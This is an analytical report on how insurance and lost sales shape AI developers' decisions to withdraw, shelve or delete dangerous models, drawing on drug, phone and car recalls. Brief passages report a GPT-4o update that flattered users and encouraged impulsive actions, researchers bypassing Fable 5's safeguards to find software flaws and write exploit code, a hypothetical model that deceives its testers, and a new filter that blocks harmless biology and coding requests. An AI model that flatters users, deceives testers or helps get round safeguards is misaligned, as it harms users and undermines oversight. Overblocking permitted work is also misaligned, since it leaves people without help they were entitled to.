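Insurance can absorb a loss before it reaches a company's shareholders and lenders, but the policies available to AI developers pay mainly for accidents. A company that withdraws a model to prevent an accident bears most of the cost itself.

Suppose a developer sells access to a model that writes control software for factory machines. Three months after release, testers find that the software sometimes switches off a machine's safety limits, though it has not yet hurt anyone. The developer withdraws the model, losing $50 million in sales and spending $10 million to contact customers, check their software and move them to an older model. It later deletes the weights.

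### Six policies and one withdrawn model

Terms vary, but typical policies would respond roughly like this:

| Policy | What triggers payment | Lost revenue | Customers' claims | Deleted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injury or property damage to others | No | Only for injury or damage | No |
| Technology errors and omissions | A claim that a faulty product or service cost a customer money | No | Possibly | No |
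| Cyber | A security breach or, in some policies, a system failure | Only after such an event | Mainly after a breach | No |
| Business interruption | Physical damage to insured property | Only after such damage | No | No |
| Product recall | A recall because of a danger named in the policy | In some policies | In some policies | Unlikely |
| Directors' and officers' | A claim against the company's leaders | No | Rarely | No |

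General liability insurance pays damages that a company legally owes for bodily injury or property damage, and the cost of defending against such claims, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Is your product recall covered* (2016). In the example no one is injured, so the policy pays nothing. It wouldn't pay for the model's weights either, because it excludes damage to the company's own products.

Technology errors and omissions insurance covers customers' financial losses. If a factory owner's production stopped because the model was withdrawn, the owner might sue, and this policy might pay. The claim would probably be small, because developers limit their liability by contract. OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability at what a business customer paid in the previous 12 months, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report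 from the Washington think tank CSIS.

Cyber insurance pays for the consequences of a security breach. Many policies also pay when a company shuts down its own systems to stop an attack from spreading. But no one has attacked the model in the example, which is dangerous because of its training. If hackers had destroyed the weights, the insurer would typically pay to restore them from a backup, but not for the income the model could have earned. It would pay nothing if managers chose to delete the weights.

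Business interruption insurance usually covers profit lost because of physical damage, such as a fire in a data centre. Withdrawing a model damages no equipment, so this insurance probably wouldn't cover the lost profit. Most American courts rejected claims from restaurants that closed during the COVID-19 pandemic because the restaurants had suffered no physical damage, even where a government had ordered the closure.

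Directors' and officers' insurance pays for legal defence and settlements, as it did in the Boeing case. If shareholders sued directors for deleting a model's weights, the insurer would pay the directors' lawyers but would not replace the weights. It would usually also pay to defend directors sued for leaving a dangerous model in use, so the insurance does not clearly favour either choice.

### Why general liability policies exclude recalls

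General liability policies also contain an exclusion for recalls. IRMI's *The recall expense exclusion* traces it to the aircraft industry, which grounds all similar planes ("sister ships") when a defect causes an accident. Insurers would pay for the crash, but not for inspecting and repairing the rest of the fleet. The law firm Simpson Thacher (2010) notes that most policies have contained such an exclusion since 1966, though a company can buy an endorsement (an amendment to the policy) that adds recall cover.

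Under the standard exclusion, a policy does not cover the cost of withdrawing, inspecting, repairing, replacing or disposing of a product because of a known or suspected fault. Disposal would presumably include deleting a model's weights. The exclusion applies whoever withdraws the product, so the policy does not cover these costs even if a government orders the withdrawal.

The insurer may still have to pay for the first failure. PropertyCasualty360's *The "Sistership" Exclusion in the CGL Form* (2008) describes a 1999 Ohio case about defects in a housing development. The court explained that the exclusion applies to the cost of removing sister products to prevent future failures, but not to damages from the first failure. If the model's software had injured a worker, the developer's policy could pay the worker's claim, but not the cost of withdrawing the model from every other factory.

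### Voluntary and ordered recalls

Basic recall insurance reimburses expenses such as notifying customers, paying staff overtime and disposing of the product. Broader policies may also replace some lost profit for a limited time.

The usual basic endorsement covers both voluntary and government-ordered recalls, provided the fault has caused injury or property damage or the company reasonably expects it to. A company doesn't have to wait for an order, but without one it may have to argue with the insurer about how dangerous the product was. Some broader policies also pay for an ordered recall when a product breaks a safety rule but is unlikely to hurt anyone, though they might not cover a voluntary recall in the same circumstances.

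The factory model could meet the injury test. A model that helps criminals steal money probably could not, because the harm is financial. It would also be hard to show that a model that deceives its testers will injure someone. The insurer could also argue that access to a model is a service, not a product. At best, basic recall cover would pay the $10 million in expenses but not the $50 million in lost sales.

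### When insurance favours leaving the model in use

Suppose the company could instead leave the model in use until a safe replacement is ready. There is an 8% chance that an accident happens first and costs the company $1 billion. The table shows what the company would expect to pay under each choice, leaving out premiums it has already paid.

| Insurance | Withdraw the model | Leave it in use |
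|---|---|---|
| None | $60 million | $80 million |
| $50 million for accidents | $60 million | $76 million |
| $300 million for accidents | $60 million | $56 million |
| $300 million for accidents, $10 million for recall expenses | $50 million | $56 million |

The company does better to withdraw the model if it is uninsured, but $300 million of accident cover makes it better off leaving the model in use, even though the danger to factory workers is the same. Economists call this effect moral hazard. Limited liability has a similar effect, but only in disasters that would ruin the company. Insurance also reduces the cost to the company of accidents it could survive.

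A small amount of recall cover is enough to reverse the decision. The accident insurer would even gain by providing it, because withdrawing the model saves the insurer an expected $24 million and the recall expenses are $10 million. But the insurer would have to learn about the danger in time, and the company has little reason to report a failed test if the insurer might then cancel the policy.

### Known faults and avoidable losses

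The table also assumes that the insurer pays after an accident, which is uncertain once the company knows about the fault. The first exclusion listed in PropertyCasualty360's *CGL coverage form* (2008), a guide to general liability policies, is for injury that the policyholder expected or intended. Many courts interpret this narrowly, and knowing that an accident has an 8% chance probably doesn't count as expecting it.

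Errors and omissions policies are often stricter. They typically exclude problems the company knew about when it bought the policy, and an insurer may be able to cancel a policy if the company hid a failed test when applying for it. A company that leaves a dangerous model in use may therefore have trouble renewing its cover. This encourages it to withdraw the model, but the renewal could be almost a year away. Such rules also give a company a reason not to test its models, since it does not have to disclose a fault it never found.

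Policyholders also generally have a duty to limit their losses. If the company left the model in use after a first injury, the insurer might refuse to pay for a second. This duty usually matters only once something has gone wrong, and liability insurers often don't pay for precautions. Many marine policies, by contrast, reimburse a shipowner for reasonable spending to save an insured ship from imminent loss.

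### Whether insurers can reward caution

Insurers could also charge less to companies that test their models well and withdraw dangerous ones. CSIS reports that underwriters at Beazley, a London insurer, ask about AI governance before they offer cover, and that Munich Re insures a mortgage-screening tool that it has evaluated. Fire insurance is an encouraging precedent, because insurers founded the organisation that writes many American fire codes.

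Cyber insurance is a less encouraging example. In a 2025 study that CSIS discusses, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded that cyber insurers had competed on price and breadth of coverage, while their security requirements stayed shallow and unevenly enforced. AI insurers also often cannot examine the most dangerous models. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that restricted releases, such as that of Anthropic's Mythos, left insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk". If an insurer cannot tell how dangerous a model is, it has no sound basis for offering a discount when the company withdraws it.

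### What developers could buy in 2025 and 2026

Most existing business policies did not mention AI, so insurers and lawyers generally assumed the policies covered it. Insurers have begun to change this. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced generative AI exclusions that took effect in January 2026. Form CG 40 47 removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) arising from generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports growing interest among insurers in this form and two related ones.

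More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS, and state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests by April. W.R. Berkley proposed excluding any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI. An insurer that files for an exclusion may not use it, and AIG said it had no current plans to do so. In July, Verisk's standards unit confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

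If the factory developer's policy included CG 40 47, it would not pay even for a worker's injury. The developer would then have a stronger reason to withdraw the model, but injured workers would depend on the developer's own money for compensation.

Specialist insurers sell some of the missing cover, in small amounts. CSIS reports limits of up to $25 million per customer at Armilla and $50 million at Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Testudo's policy covers lawsuits over generative AI. Munich Re's aiSure pays when a model's accuracy or error rate misses an agreed target, so it would not help a developer whose model performs well but is dangerous, for instance because it is very good at breaking into computers.

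Leading developers need much larger amounts. Insurance Journal (2025), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though another person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry did not have enough capacity for model providers. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, five times the $300 million reported for OpenAI. It paid part of the settlement from its own funds, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*.

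A year later, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident, as Nolan reports. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the company also disclosed rising costs for directors' and officers' insurance and uncapped promises to compensate others.

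In the earlier example of a shelved model, a disaster cost the company $10 billion. A $300 million policy would pay 3% of that, and a $50 million policy 0.5%. Insurance this small hardly affects a large developer's decision about a catastrophic danger. It could matter much more when the likely accident is smaller, as in the factory example.

OpenAI has also considered setting up a captive, an insurance company that it would own. OpenAI would still pay for accidents itself, except where the captive passed the risk on to other insurers, so a captive would do little to weaken OpenAI's reason to withdraw a dangerous model.

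### What a policy for withdrawing a model would need

Anthropic warns investors that delaying or withholding a model for safety reasons could harm its competitive position and customer relationships, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). None of the specialist policies that CSIS describes would pay for such a loss or for the value of a deleted model. Any privately written policy that does has attracted little public notice.

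This loss should be easier to insure than a catastrophe in at least one respect, because the insurer could cap the payment in advance. But the company would control the event that triggers the payment, so it might declare a disappointing model dangerous to collect the money. The contract would therefore need a danger threshold set before training, and an independent evaluator to decide whether the model had crossed it.

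The size of the payment also affects the company's incentives. Suppose the policy paid the $350 million replacement cost from the first example, but after a year competition had reduced the model's value to $50 million. The company would gain $300 million if the model failed its safety test. To avoid this, the payment would have to fall as the model aged and stay below the model's value, so that the company would bear part of the loss and keep a reason to train safer models.

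The insurer would also need proof that the company had stopped using the model, including internally. Deletion is harder to prove because checkpoints, backups or partners' copies may remain. A policy could instead pay out once the model's quarantine was verified, and require the company to return the money if it ever used the model again.

After paying for a total loss, an insurer can usually take what remains of the property and sell it. This rule would have to change for quarantined models, because it would give the insurer a claim to dangerous weights and a financial reason to preserve them.

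This insurance would be difficult to price, since there are few frontier developers and they use similar methods. A newly discovered fault could lead several of them to claim at once. If a model had a 10% chance of triggering a $350 million payment, the premium would have to be more than $35 million. Anthropic could easily set aside that much itself. A start-up with a single model would benefit more, because the payment might keep it in business after it gave up the model. But it would find the premium harder to afford.

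## Recalls and write-downs in other industries

When Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in September 2004, it wrote off $93.2 million of unsold stock. It lost seven or eight times as much in sales over the next three months, according to Merck's *2004 Annual Report*. An AI developer that withdraws a model has no stock to write off, so nearly all of its loss is in sales. Merck, Samsung and General Motors (GM) each had to give up or repair a valuable product because it was dangerous. The question in each case is which loss, if any, made the company slow to act.

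### Vioxx and the sales Merck gave up

Merck had its first warning about Vioxx more than four years before it withdrew the drug. In a trial of about 8,000 patients published in 2000, heart attacks were at least four times as common among people taking Vioxx as among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart and kept selling Vioxx, which brought in about $2.5 billion in 2003, or 11% of the company's sales.

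A later trial ruled out that explanation by comparing Vioxx with a placebo. Merck ran it mainly to test whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel, but also tracked heart problems. Patients on Vioxx had more heart attacks and strokes, and Merck withdrew the drug worldwide about a week after learning this, without an order from any regulator. In February 2005, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) voted 17 to 15 that the balance of risks and benefits supported selling Vioxx, so Merck could perhaps have kept it on the market with a stronger warning.

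The withdrawal reduced Merck's 2004 profit by $726.2 million before tax. Refunds for returned pills made up $491.6 million of this, the cost of organising the withdrawal $141.4 million, and unsold stock the rest. Merck did not write down the formula, because it had deducted its research costs from profit as it incurred them. CNNMoney (2005) reported that the company still earned $5.8 billion that year.

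Investors expected much larger losses. Merck's stock-market value fell by about $27 billion on the day of the announcement, 37 times the charge. FDAnews' *Vioxx Recall Takes Toll on Merck Earnings* reports that the company set aside another $604 million in the fourth quarter for legal defence alone. In 2007, Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American lawsuits.

Even this was probably far less than the harm to patients. FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The settlement comes to roughly $35,000 to $55,000 per case. Merck's own loss (L in the earlier formulas) was large, but patients' uncompensated harm (H) was probably larger.

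Future sales gave Merck a much stronger reason to wait than the stock and the refunds did. This doesn't prove that money caused the delay, since the naproxen explanation was scientifically plausible. But Merck was earning $2.5 billion a year from the drug, so it had an obvious reason to prefer this reassuring explanation, and it did not run a large trial specifically to test it.

After the drug was withdrawn, a small company called Tremeau Pharmaceuticals announced plans in 2017 to develop the same compound for people with joint damage caused by haemophilia.

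### The Galaxy Note 7 and a repair that failed

Samsung acted much faster. It began selling the Galaxy Note 7, its most expensive phone, in August 2016 and recalled 2.5 million in early September after several exploded or caught fire (Jung, 2016, *Samsung slashes profit estimate after Note 7 disaster*). Samsung blamed batteries from one supplier and gave customers new phones with batteries from another.

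Some of the replacement phones caught fire too, including one on a passenger plane that was about to leave the gate. Samsung scrapped the phone on 11 October 2016, less than two months after its launch (Toh, 2016, *Samsung Discontinues the Galaxy Note 7 Over Fire Concerns*). The company then tested 200,000 phones and 30,000 batteries, and announced in January 2017 that the two suppliers' batteries had different faults.

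Samsung's figures separate the loss on phones already made from the loss of future sales fairly well. The company cut its estimate of third-quarter profit from 7.8 trillion won to 5.2 trillion, a difference of about $2.3 billion, to cover the direct costs of scrapping the Note 7. It expected to lose about $3 billion more over the next two quarters because it had no Note 7 to sell. These figures leave out the first recall, which analysts thought had cost another $0.9 billion to $1.8 billion. Unlike Merck, Samsung therefore lost about as much on phones it had already made as on future sales.

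The brand recovered quickly. Fortune (2016) reported that Samsung hoped to bring fourth-quarter profit back to about the previous year's level by selling other phones, and its actual profit was higher. Samsung also kept the design, and in July 2017 it sold about 400,000 phones in South Korea built from unused Note 7 handsets and parts, with smaller batteries.

The prospect of future sales doesn't seem to have delayed the first recall, but it may have led Samsung to put the phone back on sale too soon. The company replaced the battery before it fully understood what caused the fires. A more innocent explanation is that the first supplier's batteries really were faulty, so Samsung had good reason to think it had found the cause. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it retrained a model to remove one dangerous behaviour and released it again without checking for others.

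### The ignition switch that GM did not recall for a decade

GM could have avoided one of the car industry's deadliest faults for less than $3 million. The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars turned too easily. If a driver's knee or a heavy key ring moved it, the engine could stall and the front airbags would not inflate in a crash.

GM's engineers knew about the weak switch before production began in 2002, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors* (2015). After drivers complained of stalling, GM rejected a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car and advised dealers on how to reduce the risk. In 2006 an engineer approved a stronger switch. The Truth About Cars' *Too Big To Fail, Too Confused To Operate* (2014) reports that the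 new switch added 90 cents to the cost of the part and about $400,000 for tooling. At those prices, putting it in all 2.6 million cars that GM later recalled would have cost about $2.7 million.

GM did not recall any of the cars until February 2014. CNNMoney (2015) reported that its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries and paid $594.5 million. According to Reuters, the switch cost GM more than $2 billion in all, including $900 million paid to the US government.

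Anton Valukas, a lawyer whom GM hired to investigate the delay, gave the most benign explanation for it. In *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (Valukas, 2014), he told the Senate that the engineers had not realised that a stalled car's airbags would fail. They treated stalling as a nuisance, so GM's committees debated whether each possible repair was worth the money. Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, said the investigation had found no evidence that any employee had traded safety for cost. If so, employees weighed the cost of a repair only against the nuisance of stalling, because they didn't know that lives were at stake.

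That cannot explain the last two years of the delay. By the spring of 2012, GM staff, including some supervisors and lawyers, knew that the switch could disable the airbags. The company was supposed to tell the regulator within five days but took about 20 months. Employees kept the investigation outside the normal recall process until GM could "fully package, present, explain, and handle" the problem, in the prosecutors' words. According to the chairman's opening statement in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), Valukas had found incompetence and neglect but no cover-up. But in 2015 GM admitted that it had failed to disclose the defect and misled consumers.

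The delay did little to protect a valuable product. GM didn't own the cars, and by 2012 it no longer sold new ones with the faulty switch, though its dealers were still selling used ones that GM had certified as safe. Employees seem to have been protecting the company's reputation and perhaps their own. The threat of lawsuits did not make them act faster. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) reports that GM's outside lawyers had warned by 2011 of costly verdicts.

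In 2014 GM recalled more than 30 million vehicles for various faults, at a total cost of $4.1 billion, and still sold a record number of cars, according to Hartford Business Journal's *GM's total recall cost*. Any fear among its staff that customers would leave was therefore mostly mistaken. CBS News' *GM 2014 profit slumps on recall costs* reported that the company also made a profit of $2.8 billion that year.

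A small record-keeping failure made the delay worse. The engineer who approved the stronger switch in 2006 did not give it a new part number, so investigators could not understand why newer cars had fewer of these accidents. In 2013 an expert working for a victim's family took two switches apart and found the difference. AI developers often update a model without changing its name. If an update happens to remove a dangerous behaviour and nobody records the change, staff may not realise that older checkpoints still have the fault.

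### Cruise, from suspension to closure

GM's robotaxi company, Cruise, is a closer match for an AI developer because its main product was software. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over (Axios, *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*, 2024).

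Cruise told journalists and officials about the other driver but did not fully disclose the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that Cruise's staff had not set out to deceive regulators. In its report, which Luu quotes at length, the firm wrote that the company's leaders were "fixated on correcting the inaccurate media narrative" that Cruise had caused the accident. On 24 October California suspended the company's driverless permits, which Cruise said was partly because of the incomplete disclosure. A few days later the company grounded all its driverless cars (Hull and Welch, 2023, *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*).

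Cruise's cars stayed on the road for about three weeks after the accident. The company needed its permits and the public's trust to expand, which gave its leaders a reason to play down the accident, but doing so lost them both. The car's software was a smaller problem, and Cruise updated it in November to stop cars from pulling over after similar crashes.

The write-downs came later, beginning in June 2024, when Cruise stopped work on the Origin, a robotaxi without a steering wheel. It took a $0.6 billion charge, mostly for Origin assets it no longer needed. When GM stopped funding robotaxis altogether in December, Cruise recorded another $0.5 billion for job cuts, leases and some intangible assets, according to General Motors. Together these charges were about a tenth of the more than $10 billion in operating losses that KQED found in GM's reports since 2016. Like most AI developers, Cruise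 had already expensed the bulk of its spending.

GM gave up its robotaxi business despite those losses, but it did so for commercial reasons. General Motors' *GM to refocus autonomous driving development on personal vehicles* (2024) cites the time and money needed to expand the service and the growing competition. The company expected to save more than $1 billion a year, whereas the owner of a shelved AI model would save almost nothing by deleting it.

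GM kept Cruise's technology and merged Cruise's engineers with its own. *From 'hands-free' to 'eyes-off'* (St. John and Householder, 2026) reports that GM plans to sell a Cadillac in 2028 that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. *GM Targets 'Eyes-Off' Autonomous Driving for Pickups, SUVs* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the feature will also come to GM's most profitable vehicles. GM may return to robotaxis as well. Its product chief, Sterling Anderson, expects work on private cars to lead there, according to *GM says its self-driving cars will eventually double as robotaxis* (Popa, 2026). It is unclear how much of Cruise's original software the new cars will use.

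### What larger samples show

Famous cases are a poor guide to how companies usually behave, because journalists and prosecutors pay most attention to the worst ones. Several studies have examined larger numbers of recalls.

Ujjal Mukherjee, George Ball, Kaitlin Wowak and their co-authors studied 3,117 American car recalls from 1966 to 2013 in *Hiding in the Herd* (2022) and found that 73% came in clusters. A typical cluster began after 16 days without a recall, lasted 34 days and included 7.6 recalls after the first. The first company's share price fell by up to 67% more than those of the companies that followed.

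This gives carmakers a reason to wait until a competitor has announced a recall. Recalls could also cluster without this strategy, for instance if several companies buy the same faulty part or a regulator starts looking at one kind of defect. Those causes less easily explain the difference in share prices, though investors may be less surprised by the later recalls. AI developers might also prefer not to be the first to withdraw a model. But there are only a few frontier developers, so one that waited for a competitor to go first could wait many months.

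Debt also seems to affect recalls. Omesh Kini, Jaideep Shenoy and Venkat Subramaniam (2017) combined companies' accounts with recall records from the American regulators for cars, consumer products, and food and drugs. Companies with more debt, or at greater risk of financial distress, had more recalls and more serious ones, probably because they spent less on quality. The study doesn't measure delays, so it doesn't show whether debt makes companies slower to act once they find a fault. If debt did make companies hide faults, the recall records would undercount them. For AI developers, the result suggests that financial pressure may reduce safety work during training, well before anyone has to decide what to do with a dangerous model.

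Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak (2015) found that companies that paid their chief executives more in stock options had more recalls. Options reward risk because they gain value when the share price rises but can't fall below zero. The link between options and recalls was weaker when the chief executive was a founder or had been in the job for a long time. That is mildly reassuring about OpenAI and Anthropic, whose founders still run them, but a founder may also find it harder to give up a model.

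The most direct evidence on timing comes from medical products. Kaitlin Wowak, George Ball, Corinne Post and David Ketchen (2021) studied 4,271 recalls by 92 companies between 2002 and 2013, and measured how long each company took to act after it learned of a defect. Companies with at least one woman on the board recalled the most dangerous products 28 days (35%) sooner than those with all-male boards. Companies don't choose directors at random, so better-run companies may both appoint more women and recall products faster. Still, a four-week difference between companies in the same industry suggests that they have considerable freedom over when to act.

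Studies disagree about whether investors reward a quick recall. Yubo Chen, Shankar Ganesan and Yong Liu (2009) found that share prices fell further when a consumer goods company recalled a product proactively than when it waited. Investors may have assumed that a company that acted so early knew about a serious danger. Meike Eilert and colleagues (2017) found the opposite in the car industry, where share prices fell further when companies delayed. They also found that companies took longer to recall cars with more severe problems, perhaps partly because these are harder to investigate.

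The earlier study is more worrying for AI, because a developer that withdraws a model after a failed safety test acts before anyone has been hurt. Investors can see the lost sales but not the accident that the company prevented. All of these studies also leave out dangerous products that companies never recalled, where financial pressure may have had the greatest effect.

### Why most recalls resemble shelving

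None of the companies in the four cases destroyed the thing that would have been hardest to replace.

| Case | What the company did | What it kept | Nearest response for an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vioxx | Stopped all sales | The formula and trial data | Shelving |
| Note 7, first recall | Replaced the phones | The phone's design | Repair and release |
| Note 7, second recall | Stopped production | The design and many parts | Shelving |
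| Ignition switch | Replaced the switch | The cars' design | Repair |
| Cruise | Grounded the cars, later closed the service | The software and many engineers | Shelving, then use in another product |

The four cases are useful evidence about whether companies will stop selling a dangerous product, but very weak evidence about whether a company would delete a model's weights. Samsung could have crushed every Note 7 and still made another from the same design for a few hundred dollars. Merck could not have destroyed the formula for Vioxx, because it was in published patents. A model's weights are both the product and the master copy, so a developer that deletes them has to train a new model to replace them.

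Withdrawing an AI model is also much easier than recalling a car. GM had to find more than two million cars and persuade their owners to bring them in, while a developer can switch off a model on its own servers in minutes. Samsung did something similar in December 2016, when it sent out an update that stopped the remaining American Note 7s from charging. But a developer can return a shelved model to service within a day, whereas Samsung would have had to restart its factories to bring back the Note 7.

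The costs would also differ. Refunds and unsold stock made up 81% of Merck's immediate charge for withdrawing Vioxx. An AI developer would have few such expenses, so it could claim little from basic recall insurance. It would mainly lose future sales, the same loss that gave Merck a reason to doubt the evidence against Vioxx. Most of those sales would come in the model's first months, whereas a drug can sell for many years.

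Victims and regulators also have more influence over drug and car makers than over AI developers. Vioxx patients knew what they had taken, and the families of people who died in a Cobalt could have the ignition switch examined. Their lawsuits made Merck and GM pay for part of the harm, and the GM lawsuits also uncovered the cause. If criminals used a stolen model to attack a hospital, the patients might never find out which model was used or who trained it. The developer would then have less to fear from keeping the weights than Merck had from continuing to sell Vioxx.

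Merck, Samsung and GM could all afford recalls because they had many other products. Vioxx brought in about a ninth of Merck's sales, and Samsung's other phones kept its mobile business from making a loss. Like the small drug firms that Guedj and Scharfstein studied, a start-up with one model has no other products to make up for lost revenue.

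## AI models that were withheld, quarantined or taken offline

Merck and Samsung each stopped selling a dangerous product but kept the means to make it again. OpenAI and Anthropic similarly seem to have kept the models they held back or withdrew between April 2025 and September 2026. Neither company has said it deleted any of them. These cases are therefore useful evidence about when a developer will give up sales or slow its research, but they reveal little about when it would delete a model.

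### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version agreed with people too readily. OpenAI later admitted that the update had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. That is dangerous when people ask a chatbot about their health or relationships.

OpenAI responded within days. Late on 27 April it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, and the next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The company reported no financial loss. It probably lost very little, because its customers got back the model they had been using a week earlier.

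The danger had been hard to see partly because the update looked like a commercial success. OpenAI had trained it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to like answers that flatter them. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but a small user trial suggested that people liked it, and OpenAI launched the update. A fault that pleases customers raises the owner's estimate of what the model will earn.

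OpenAI has not said what happened to the weights of the flattering version. It may well have kept a copy, because it promised new tests for flattery, and a model known to flatter users would help check that those tests work.

GPT-4o was harder to withdraw than the update. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but many users missed the older model's warmer manner, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, after announcing that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. By then OpenAI faced several lawsuits that blamed GPT-4o for suicides and delusions. The lawsuits gave the company reason both to stop offering the model and to keep its weights as evidence. OpenAI still had the weights in February, as it continued to sell software developers access to the model.

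### Claude Mythos Preview, withheld for nine weeks

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release to everyone. It offered the model to only about 40 organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, for defensive work (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic wanted to let them repair important software before attackers had a similar model.

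Anthropic made this decision itself and kept to it from 7 April until 9 June. It then released Fable 5, a model with similar abilities and strong safeguards, to the general public, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to approved partners. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company released Fable 5 at that point because it had become more confident in the safeguards. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

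Anthropic has not said what the nine weeks cost it in lost sales. Meanwhile, its annual revenue run rate, which scales up recent revenue to a full year, rose from $30 billion in early April to more than $47 billion in May, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model*. The company might have grown faster with Mythos on general sale, but its other products were selling well enough that it could afford to hold back its best model for a while.

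Anthropic's partners, and presumably its own staff, kept using the weights throughout. It is unclear whether Mythos 5 has the same weights as the preview or newly trained ones.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered people inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

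The government was worried about a report from Amazon, whose researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic considered the problem minor. In its later tests, every model it tried could write the same code, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* pointed out that the government had not published the order or its reasons. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether officials knew of something worse.

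According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Amodei had resisted the administration's requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily. In its statement, Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The company had strong financial reasons to resist, because Fable 5 was its most valuable new product and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. But it had withheld Mythos Preview by choice two months earlier, and its tests support its claim that the reported danger was small. The case is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic would keep selling a model it believed to be dangerous.

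Some critics thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus wrote, "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand" (quoted in Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). If Girnus is right, a developer that explains frankly why it is withholding a model makes the government more likely to restrict that model later. Other developers might decide to say less about their models' dangers.

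Access returned in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, described as "certain trusted partners" in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). The department lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back on Anthropic's services on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Customers of the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services got it back soon afterwards.

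Anthropic also had to make the product slightly worse. It trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that users soon complained about blocked biology questions and tighter limits on coding.

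Anthropic must have kept the weights of both models, since it put them back into service within three weeks. It is unclear whether its American employees could use the models internally while customers could not.

### What the shutdown cost Anthropic

Nobody has published a measured loss. Anthropic warns of "material revenue losses" in its prospectus, but Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) connects that phrase with the company's dispute with the Pentagon in February. For the June order, Anthropic warns of damage to its reputation and says the government could take similar action again.

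The lost sales were probably small. Subscribers had Fable 5 at no extra cost until 22 June, so they had no separate Fable charge to stop paying during the first ten days of the shutdown. Customers who paid by usage could switch to Opus 4.8, which remained available. Fable 5 cost $50 per million tokens (word fragments) of output and Opus $25, according to FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026). A customer who moved the same work to Opus would therefore still have paid Anthropic half as much for output.

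At May's rate of $47 billion a year, the whole company took in about $2.4 billion every 19 days. If the shutdown had cost it 5% of that, a share invented for illustration, it would have lost about $120 million. Any such loss is impossible to separate from the company's growth, which had taken its annual run rate above $65 billion by July, according to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*.

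Investors' reaction may have mattered more, but the evidence is weak. Malwa reports in *Anthropic pre-IPO shares drop 3.7% after US government orders shutdown* that a contract that let traders bet on Anthropic's value before it listed fell 3.7% after the shutdown. Applied to the $965 billion valuation from Anthropic's last funding round, that drop would be about $36 billion. But traders had only $8.6 million at stake in the contract, too little to set a reliable price for a company of this size.

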